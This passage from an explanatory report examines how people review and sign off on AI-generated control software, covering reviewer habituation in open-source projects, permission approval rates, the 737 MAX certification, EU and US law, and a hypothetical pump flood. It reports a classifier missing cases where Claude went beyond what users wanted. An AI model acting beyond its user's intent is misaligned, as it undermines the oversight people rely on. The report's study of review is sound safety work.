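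In ordinary use, users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans in which Claude describes what it intends to do. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how many faults they found. But they often say no when they have something they can judge, which is one argument for asking people to approve plans.

Many users had also stopped deciding on each command individually. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The same could happen at a plant that requires too many signatures, for example if a standing approval for "minor" changes gradually expanded to cover more changes.

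Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. For someone who approves every action carefully, the post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression". The comparison group in the 2026 experiment is people who mostly click "approve", and control engineers should not assume they belong to either group without measuring how carefully they review.

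### Reviews in open-source projects

Open-source projects offer a larger record because their reviews are public. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, another person reviews it, and someone merges it into the shared code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed merged pull requests in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI use from traces such as an agent's name in the change history, so the "no trace" group of pull requests also contains some AI-written code.

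| Merged pull requests | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person other than the author | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, weighted by each repository's contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Lines per reviewed request | about 370 | about 600 | about 770 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

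Over the whole later period, the review rate for requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other requests. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of requests. The lower rate therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-written changes per contributor, rather than from a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

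The fall in comments is more robust. Comments per 1,000 lines dropped by more than half, including on requests with no trace of AI. Most of that drop comes from larger requests, since comments per request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read, which exaggerates the decline. Better code would also attract fewer comments.

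A request counts as reviewed even if the reviewer only clicked "approve", so the review rate can stay at almost 80 percent while reviewers read much less closely. Similarly, a plant can have a signature on every program whether or not anyone read the code.

Review was rarest among the accounts that merged the most requests. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 requests in one quarter, whether or not they used AI. These accounts' share of merged requests rose from 4.7 percent in early 2024 to 15.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' requests at the start and 20 percent in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, however, the June figure was 44 percent. Much of the decline therefore came from new or previously quiet repositories rather than from established projects abandoning review.

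#### Evidence that review recovered

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual level for pull requests written by people. Projects apparently merged agents' work without review at first, then returned to their normal procedure.

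Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of the agents' requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5 percent for the equivalent group of human-written requests. Agents' code gets more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The functional safety standards' rules on independence support treating the developer as the author. A company that reports "100 percent human review" should say which definition it uses.

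#### The same reviewers over time

Averages across projects can hide changes in individual reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in the first seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so these reviewers were far from approving everything.

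Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a growing queue. Agents' requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written requests in the same repositories declined, so neither easier changes nor a general loss of strictness explains the trend well.

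Yu and colleagues consider habituation under growing workload the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems in a change will approve it and write fewer comments, whether the code has improved or the reviewer has stopped looking for them.

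A second analysis of the same reviewers also weakens the case that they were merely rubber-stamping code. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined about 10,000 comments to see whether reviewers wrote more vaguely as they gained experience. They measured the variety of words, references to specific code and requests for action, and found no steady decline in any of them. However, the analysis cannot cover comments that less attentive reviewers never wrote, and those are the ones that matter for a missed fault.

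### Who does the extra work

A coding tool saves time for the person who submits a change, but someone else has to spend time checking it. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent called it "unfair and unsustainable" when a change saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

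The survey's term for this is reviewability debt, the work left to the reviewer when a change arrives without a clear purpose, suitable tests or a person who will maintain it. For the reservoir pump program, that work would include answering the open questions about the valve and the Stop button. If the engineer who prompted the model has not answered them, the reviewer must either answer them or approve the program without answers.

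Respondents said they were stricter with AI-written changes. When a change had passed its automated tests and claimed only to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52 percent would probably accept it without further explanation if it came from a person, but only 20 percent if it came from an AI. The survey always asked about the AI version second and worded the question slightly differently, so the true difference may be smaller. Their caution makes sense for regenerated control software, but it contrasts with the rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate*. People may distrust AI-written code in principle and still become less careful after many uneventful reviews.

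Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 practitioner blog posts and Reddit threads, which they labeled using language models. In these accounts, reviewers read less closely as the queue grows, and long hours of reviewing make them less willing to do it well. One writer said of engineers with 200 AI-written requests to review per sprint (typically two weeks) that "they're skimming, not reading". Reviewers are also described as less careful when code looks polished. The posts are opinions, many from early adopters or companies with something to sell, but they can help researchers decide what to measure.

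Survey respondents made 171 suggestions for team rules, some of which would protect reviewers' time. About one in six would limit the volume of AI-written changes, for example by capping how many one person may have open at once. A similar share would send sensitive changes to a designated expert. A cap slows code generation and makes the person who created the changes wait.

Requiring senior engineers to approve all AI-generated code can make the bottleneck worse. If 20 junior engineers each submit 1,000 generated lines a day to one senior engineer, that engineer must review the same 20,000 lines as in the opening example. In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon had begun to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers after a series of outages. Amazon disputes this. According to Fortune (2026), the company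 said that it had introduced no new approval requirements, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

### Delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a precedent for an authority that cannot examine everything it approves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated some certification work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, partly because it has limited staff. In 2005, it set up a programme that gave companies such as Boeing more authority to do this work. Boeing paid the employees who certified parts of an aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

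The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both accidents involved MCAS, flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Several layers of approval failed to stop this flaw, even though people wrote the software and its length was not the problem.

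*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. It found that Boeing's authorised representatives could not act independently of the company, and that some raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The report also blamed production pressure, as Boeing was competing to deliver a more fuel-efficient aircraft.

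Two staff surveys show how the people in this arrangement saw it:

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2016 | Authorised representatives | 39% had experienced "undue pressure" |
| FAA, draft of February 2020 | Staff of its aircraft certification service | 54% said the FAA did not delegate certification appropriately |
| FAA, draft of February 2020 | Staff of its aircraft certification service | 56% saw too much outside influence on the agency, with an effect on safety |

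The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA gave final approval without information it needed, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising Boeing's representatives.

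A process plant that uses generated code has some of the same weaknesses and fewer outside checks. The reviewer may report to the manager who promised the start-up date. If the reviewer relies on the model's test report, and the functional safety assessor relies on the reviewer, both can sign off on code that no one has read. This reliance becomes more tempting as the amount of code grows, and an approver further up the chain cannot detect it from the paperwork.

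### When a high approval rate is justified

A careful reviewer will approve nearly all the code if nearly all of it is sound, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of careless review. Most commands Claude Code asks to run are routine, and coding models improved considerably during the periods these studies cover. Reviewers can also reasonably spend less time on work from a source with a good record, as engineers do with experienced colleagues. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents' code had improved, and they had no direct measure of its quality.

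The approval rate alone cannot settle the question. If reviewers never reject sound code, it equals 1 − *f* × *d*, where *f* is the share of programs with a serious fault and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer stops. Very different situations produce the same 97 percent:

| Programs with a serious fault | Faulty programs the reviewer stops | Approval rate | Faulty programs approved per 1,000 submitted |
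|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 97% | 30 |
| 22% | 13.6% | 97% | 190 |

A company has to measure *f* or *d* separately to tell these cases apart. It can estimate *d* by planting known faults in programs before normal review and removing the faults before the code can reach a controller. It can estimate how many approved programs are faulty by having a second engineer, who doesn't know the first verdict, re-examine a random sample of them without time pressure. The second engineer will miss some faults too, so this estimate is a minimum.

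The two explanations predict different trends. If the approval rate rises because the code is getting better, reviewers should keep finding the same share of planted faults while the second engineer finds fewer real ones in approved programs. If it rises because reviewers have stopped looking, they should find a smaller share of planted faults, especially late in a long series. Both can happen at once, because better code gives reviewers fewer reasons to stay alert. The number of faults that get through could then fall even as approval becomes less useful.

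These measurements need more data than a single plant is likely to have. An organization would need to plant nearly 400 faults in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical confidence, a drop from 50 to 40 percent in the share that reviewers find. A vendor or a large engineering firm could collect that many across its projects, but a waterworks with a few changes a month could not. Even ten planted faults, however, would reveal a reviewer who finds none.

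Reviewers learn slowly from faults that appear in operation. If one program in 500 has a dangerous fault and a reviewer approves ten programs a week, the reviewer receives about one such program a year. The fault may stay hidden until a sensor sticks or a valve jams, perhaps years after approval. Meanwhile, the reviewer sees hundreds of approved programs run without trouble and has little reason to read the next one more carefully.

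## What rules require of the person who signs

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a person must approve control software because an AI tool wrote it. Some rules require approval of a change regardless of who or what wrote it, and others make a company pay for the damage if the software fails. The technical standards for safety functions require more, but they bind a company only where a law, regulator or contract requires their use. For a waterworks' ordinary pump program, the company's own procedure may be the only rule that requires a signature.

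### Is generated code an "AI system"?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI systems, which raises the question of whether a program counts as one because a language model wrote it. Under the Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A language model does this, but the water tank program appears not to, since it only compares a level with 30 and 80 in the same way on every pass.

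The text around the definition makes the answer less obvious. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". An engineer may have chosen the tank's thresholds, but the model wrote the rules, so the exclusion does not literally apply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that not every element of the definition must be present both while developers build a system and while it runs, and that the inference can happen during the building phase. On that reading, someone could argue that the tank program is an AI system because a machine built it by inference, even though the program infers nothing now.

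The argument is weak because it confuses the language model with the program it wrote. In the Commission's example of a spam filter, training on labelled emails produces the filter that sorts the mail. For the tank, training produced a language model, which then wrote a separate program. That program follows explicit instructions, much like the "basic data processing" that the Commission places outside the definition, although the Commission describes such systems as running on "fixed human-programmed rules". The argument would also give two identical programs a different legal status if an engineer wrote one and a model generated the other.

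Ordinary generated code is therefore probably not an AI system, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft version, the Commission's examples have no obvious logic and magnify the contradictions in recital 12. Programs like the rolling mill controllers are harder to classify. A search kept the versions that scored best in a simulation, so trial results shaped the rules, which is closer to machine learning.

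### When the AI Act requires human oversight

The coding tool is an AI system, but the Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk ones. One high-risk category, in Annex III, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, such components protect the infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A device that monitors water pressure fits that description, but an AI that ran the pumps would not, because the water supply could not function without it.

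The category is narrower still in the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, points out, the operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same AI could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at the next. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft:

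| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor in the network | None listed |
| Gas | None listed | Predicting pipeline maintenance, with independent safety systems in place |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies that an operator then checks |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |

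The two electricity examples could describe the same product, and none of the examples is a coding tool. A tool that writes the petrol tank's trip program months before start-up is not a component of the tank, so it probably isn't high-risk. An agent that can rewrite the safety logic of a running plant comes much closer to being high-risk, because the European Commission considers controlling a system that performs a safety function to be a safety function itself.

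A vendor's marketing can also put its tool in the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool sold as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. Mistral AI, a French company, states on its *Vibe Code* page that its coding tool is not a high-risk system.

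The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for the Annex III categories and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

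Even then, the Act will not require anyone to sign for each output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, requires two competent people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act has no such rule for water or electricity.

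Article 14 names automation bias, requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the provider's duty is to enable this awareness. That is a modest duty, since experiments on automation bias suggest that people who know a machine can fail still follow it. An inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning much more easily than whether overseers notice faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

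### European laws on products

Three other EU laws cover ordinary software as well as AI, so they matter more for generated code.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components must be safe | January 20, 2027 | The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements must be secure | September 11, 2026, for reporting; December 11, 2027, for most other duties | The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity |
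| Product Liability Directive | Companies compensate people harmed by defective products | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Nobody |

The Machinery Regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it separately. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. AI-generated code does not belong to that group because it stays fixed once an engineer has loaded it. The person who signs the declaration of conformity vouches for the whole machine on the manufacturer's behalf and need not have read any of its code.

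The regulation may also make a plant's owner a manufacturer if the owner changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan, the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. The change can be purely digital. If a waterworks engineer has an AI model rewrite a pump's safety program, the waterworks could therefore take on the duties of the pump's manufacturer.

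The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machines that contain AI. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. A manufacturer should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security, not whether a pump starts at the right level. Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, supply security updates and keep a list of the software components. Generated code can make compliance harder. *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, a legal blog post, warns that developers may unknowingly add malware because checking every package an AI suggests "defeats the point of automation". The Act applies to products that companies supply commercially,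 so it covers a contractor's controller but not a program the waterworks writes for its own use.

The Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and explicitly includes software. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. According to KI-Codex, a German legal site, software that a machine can execute is a product, while source code alone counts as information. A program loaded into a PLC is therefore a product.

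Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for injury and for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. They claim against companies, such as the manufacturer or importer, not against the employee who approved the program. A signed review form is no defence for the company, because its liability doesn't depend on fault.

### Power grids and nuclear plants in the United States

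The closest American rule to a compulsory signature on control software applies to the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage network, and one of them, CIP-010, covers changes to the computer systems that run it. Version 4, which took effect in October 2022, requires a utility to record a baseline for each important system, including its operating system, open network ports and any custom software. The utility must authorise and document every change from this baseline.

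The utility must also identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For the highest-impact systems, such as large control centres, it must test the change first. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include a change request authorised by a person or group entitled to do so. If a utility lists its breaker programs as custom software, an AI-generated one needs the same authorisation as any other.

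But CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard. A manager could properly authorise a program after confirming that it adds no new network port, even if its logic would open the wrong breaker. PRC-027, a separate standard for protection systems, comes closer to requiring a check of the logic itself, because it requires a review of newly developed settings. Neither standard covers waterworks or most local distribution equipment.

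Nuclear plants have the strictest rule. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires a person or group other than the designers to check that a design is adequate, though both may work for the same organisation. Design changes need controls comparable to those for the original design. As under IEC 61508, an engineer who prompted a model for the code could hardly count as the independent checker. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations as a whole, so the wording may change.

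### The engineer's seal

For some engineering work in the United States, the person who signs must be a licensed professional engineer. These engineers put a personal seal on plans and reports, and may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". The model law that many states follow defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work.

Whether an engineer meets this test depends on their part in the decisions, not just on a final review. An engineer could meet it by deciding how the pump should behave when a sensor fails, having a model write the code, and then checking the code against that decision. Receiving 600 finished lines with a clean test report would probably not be enough, however good the code.

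The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a similar situation in case 24-02. An engineer used AI drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only at a high level. The plans omitted safety features that local regulations required. The board did not object to the software itself but found that the engineer had failed to exercise responsible charge.

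The seal covers less control software than one might expect. Many states exempt people who work on their own employer's equipment, including staff at utilities and manufacturers. When a project does need a seal, engineers usually put it on the drawings and the written description of how the plant should behave. The generated program may then depart from the sealed description, even if that description is sound.

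### The guidance of December 2025

In their December 3, 2025, advice on AI in industrial plants, CISA and its partner agencies state plainly that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but they do not specify which humans. They ask companies to assign clear roles to everyone involved, from vendors to operators, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

Their definition of AI is much broader than the EU's. They count ladder logic routines and some safety instrumented systems as AI that doesn't use machine learning, so a ladder logic program is AI even if an engineer wrote it by hand. Their main advice, however, concerns machine learning and language models in operation.

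Two of the agencies' statements therefore apply only by extension to code written in advance: their warning that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and their call for human intervention where AI updates control logic. A company could respect the warning by having an engineer choose the trip level and letting the model write only the line of code that applies it.

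Some of the less prominent advice suits coding tools better. Companies should log an AI's actions under an identity separate from any person's, which would show later whether an engineer or an agent changed a line of code. They should also negotiate contracts that require the vendor to explain its AI features and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and that let the operator switch those features off.

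Although the advice is voluntary, it could matter in a lawsuit, because a court deciding whether a utility took reasonable care may look at what government agencies had recommended.

### A flooded pumping station

Suppose a contractor looks after a sewage pumping station for a European waterworks. A pump empties a pit whenever the pit fills up. In March 2027, the waterworks complains that ripples in the pit keep starting the pump for a second or two. The existing line is:

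```
PumpRun := (LevelRequest OR FloatHigh) AND NOT MotorOverload;
```

`LevelRequest` depends on the level sensor. `FloatHigh` comes from a float switch that starts the pump if the sensor fails. The contractor's engineer asks a language model to add a ten-second delay and receives:

```
StartDelay(IN := LevelRequest, PT := T#10s);
PumpRun := StartDelay.Q AND NOT MotorOverload;
```

The delay works, but the float switch is missing. The engineer raises the level in a simulation, sees the pump start after ten seconds and signs the review. The operations manager at the waterworks reads the test report and signs the form that authorizes loading the program. In a storm two months later, the level sensor sticks at a low reading, and sewage floods the station's electrical equipment and a neighbour's cellar.

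The engineer signed to vouch for the delay and the manager to vouch for the paperwork. Neither signature covered the float switch. The AI Act gives the neighbour little help, because the pump program is probably not an AI system and the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

| Party | Who might claim, and how | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The neighbour, under product liability law; the waterworks, under its contract | Whether the new program counts as a product that the contractor supplied, and what testing the contract required |
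| Waterworks | The neighbour, under national law on negligence or on sewage works | Whether it approved changes with reasonable care |
| Vendor of the AI tool | The contractor, under its contract; possibly the neighbour | Whether the tool was defective, or made an error that it had told users to check for |
| Engineer and manager | Their employers, through discipline or, more rarely, a claim for damages | How careless they were, and national employment law |

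The neighbour's best claim is probably against the contractor, because it doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The waterworks cannot claim for its own ruined equipment under the directive and has to rely on the contract. A claim against the AI vendor would be difficult. KI-Codex argues that an AI's output is not a product but can be a symptom of defective software, so the neighbour would have to show that the tool was defective, and vendors tell engineers to check what it writes.

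In the United States, the neighbour would more likely have to prove negligence, because courts have often treated custom software as a service rather than a product. If the waterworks were public, state law might also give it some immunity.

The outcome would depend heavily on what the companies had kept:

- the request to the model, and whether the specification mentioned the float switch
- both versions of the program, and any comparison the engineer made between them
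- the name and version of the model, and a log of which lines it changed
- the list of tests, and proof that they ran on the version that went into the controller
- the review record, including how long the engineer had for it
- the controller's alarms and readings from the night of the flood

A court would probably decide the case by comparing the two versions. The missing `FloatHigh` is easy to see when they are side by side, and a court could reasonably expect a careful engineer to have compared them. If the model had rewritten a 600-line block, the same omission would be one of hundreds of differences. The engineer would then have a better defence, and the company would find it harder to justify allowing so little time for the review.

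The law doesn't guarantee that these records exist. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but the float switch line may count as ordinary control. The change history in a Siemens controller shows who loaded a program, but not what it contained. The contractor still has good reason to keep everything, because under the Product Liability Directive a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't.

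### Blame without control

Critics of compulsory human oversight object that it can protect the company and the vendor better than the public. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the engineer at the pumping station had faced 20 regenerated programs that day, signing each one would have barely changed the risk of a flood, but an accident report could then have named the engineer as the person who approved the program.

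The objection becomes stronger as the tool improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not seriously addressing how accurate systems make people less watchful. After approving a hundred sound programs, a reviewer is less likely to find a fault in the next one but is still legally answerable for it.

The rules differ in how well they address the risk that the person who signs hasn't had time to understand the code. The Product Liability Directive largely avoids this problem by placing the cost on companies, which can pay for more reviewers or generate less code. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this duty does not cover a program that isn't an AI system. CIP-010 requires a person to authorise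 each change but does not require that they have had time to understand it.

Responsible charge comes closest to an answer, because it bars engineers from sealing work they did not control. It also puts the burden on the individual engineer, who risks a licence by signing and perhaps a job by refusing. Licensed engineers can at least point to a legal duty when a manager presses them to approve code they have not been able to check. Engineers working under a state exemption have no seal to withhold, so their right to refuse depends on their employer's procedure.

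## Arranging approval so that it still catches faults

Where the law lets a company set its own approval procedure, the company decides which programs get a close review, what the reviewer has to judge and how many changes reviewers receive each week. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to use that freedom. Most of the evidence for them comes from other fields, such as car electronics, office software and airport baggage screening.

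### Matching the review to the harm

A reviewer who can read 800 lines a day should spend that time on the lines that could do the most damage. A company could sort its programs like this:

| Program | Worst result of a fault | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports | A wrong figure | Automated checks, and a person reads a sample |
| Ordinary control with a separate safety function behind it | Extra demands on the safety function | An engineer who knows the plant reads every line that affects an output |
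| Ordinary control with nothing behind it, such as the drinking-water tank | A flood | As above, plus a second engineer who did not prompt the model |
| Safety function | Deaths | No generated code |

Keeping generated code out of safety functions adds little work, because these programs are short enough for an engineer to write by hand. The rule needs technical enforcement, since an agent such as Eigen works in the same project as the safety program. The company can deny the agent's account access to that program and compare the program's hash before and after each session to detect any changes.

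Separation still leaves the ordinary code able to cause accidents. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the usual calculation:

```
accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand
```

In King's example, a safety function has a hidden dangerous failure once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and the company tests it every year. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.02. If a demand comes once every ten years, there are 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one every 500 years. If poorer control code raises demands to one a year, as in the petrol tank example, accidents become ten times as frequent, or one every 50 years.

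HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts this kind of calculation to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands between tests. Beyond that it can give absurd answers. At 100 demands a year, it predicts two accidents a year from a function that fails only once in 25 years. King therefore uses a fuller formula, in which λ is the function's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests:

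```
accidents per year = λ × (1 − e^(−D × T / 2))
```

| Demands per year | Simple formula | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One accident in 500 years | One in 510 years |
| 1 | One in 50 years | One in 64 years |
| 10 | One in 5 years | One in 25 years |
| 100 | Two a year | One in 25 years |

Under the fuller formula, accidents become eight times as frequent when demands rise from 0.1 to 1 a year. As demands increase further, the accident frequency levels off at one in 25 years, because an accident can happen only after the safety function has failed. In this example, bad control code could make accidents at most about 20 times as frequent.

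To add 0.9 demands a year, a program would have to cause a dangerous upset about every 13 months. Analysts conventionally assume an ordinary control loop fails dangerously once in ten years. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, considers this pessimistic because a site with 200 loops would then have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. Most failures come from sensors and from valves and other final elements. The controller fails at least a hundred times less often, according to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*. Faulty code would therefore add failures in a part of the loop that has so far contributed very few.

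A plant has some margin for worse code if it has fewer demands than its analysts assumed, but analysts can also assume far too few. King describes an oil and gas project whose analysts expected rare demands on a high-pressure trip. The operators, who had worked at similar plants, estimated 22 a year.

Some ordinary code also counts as protection in the risk analysis. In Beedle's example, a vessel can overfill because the level control fails (0.1 times a year) or because an operator makes a mistake at start-up (0.2 times a year). With the other protections but no high-pressure trip, these causes would lead to 0.0001 and 0.00002 deaths a year respectively. The second figure assumes that an alarm in the ordinary control system catches nine out of ten operator errors. If a regenerated program silences the alarm, the second figure rises to 0.0002 and the total from 0.00012 to 0.0003. Even with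 the trip, the expected deaths would then be two and a half times what the company tolerates. A company that grades programs by consequence should first mark every alarm and control loop on which its risk analysis relies.

### Approving the specification and the test plan

Another proposal is for people to approve the requirements, the list of hazards and the test plan, and for tools to compare the code with them. The best argument for it comes from accidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analysed 34 control-system incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists their primary causes:

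| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Coding falls under design and implementation, so a perfect programmer would have prevented at most about five of the 34 incidents. The analysis is small and dates from 1995, and language models may make different mistakes from the engineers of that time.

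For the pump that fills the waterworks' tank from the reservoir, the approver could receive a table like this:

| Situation | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| The reservoir runs low | The pump stops and stays off until an operator presses Start |
| The valve has not opened 15 seconds after the command | The pump stays off and an alarm sounds |
| The PLC restarts during a transfer | The pump stays off until an operator presses Start |
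| The wire to the Stop button breaks | The pump stops |

An engineer who knows pumps can judge each row without reading Structured Text, and a tool can turn each row into a test or a formal property. People also seem more willing to object at this level, just as Claude Code users were more willing to object to plans than to single commands.

#### Putting code into plain language

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*. Their system translates generated Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description can't leave out what the code does unnoticed. A language model compares the description with the original request, marks suspicious lines and generates questions about what the user intended. After the user confirms or corrects those lines, a model checker tests the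 code against the properties in the approved text.

The team first examined about 200 faults from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. More than 80 percent were visible in the English description, and a reader could usually recognise them from the faulty line and the lines around it. Among the visible faults, 44 to 47 percent arose because the model had filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. In one example, the model silently returns a default value instead of reporting an error. A control program with this fault could return a level of 50 percent whenever the sensor fails.

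With the system, the share of correct programs rose from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent, depending on the test. The tasks came from data processing and finance. A description of the code covers only what the code contains. Yuan and colleagues also found faults that the English text did not reveal, mostly wrong uses of library functions. Timer and counter blocks, whose behaviour depends on when the program calls them, are a close equivalent in PLC programs.

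#### How well people judge a specification

Experiments on formal specifications are less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules would always lead a team of robots to win a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that they allowed a defeat, or that no plan could satisfy them. They were right 45 percent of the time. About half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have been right slightly more often.

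Participants tended to approve the rule sets, judging most valid ones correctly and most of those that allowed a defeat wrongly. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so plain language alone may not help much when the logic is complicated.

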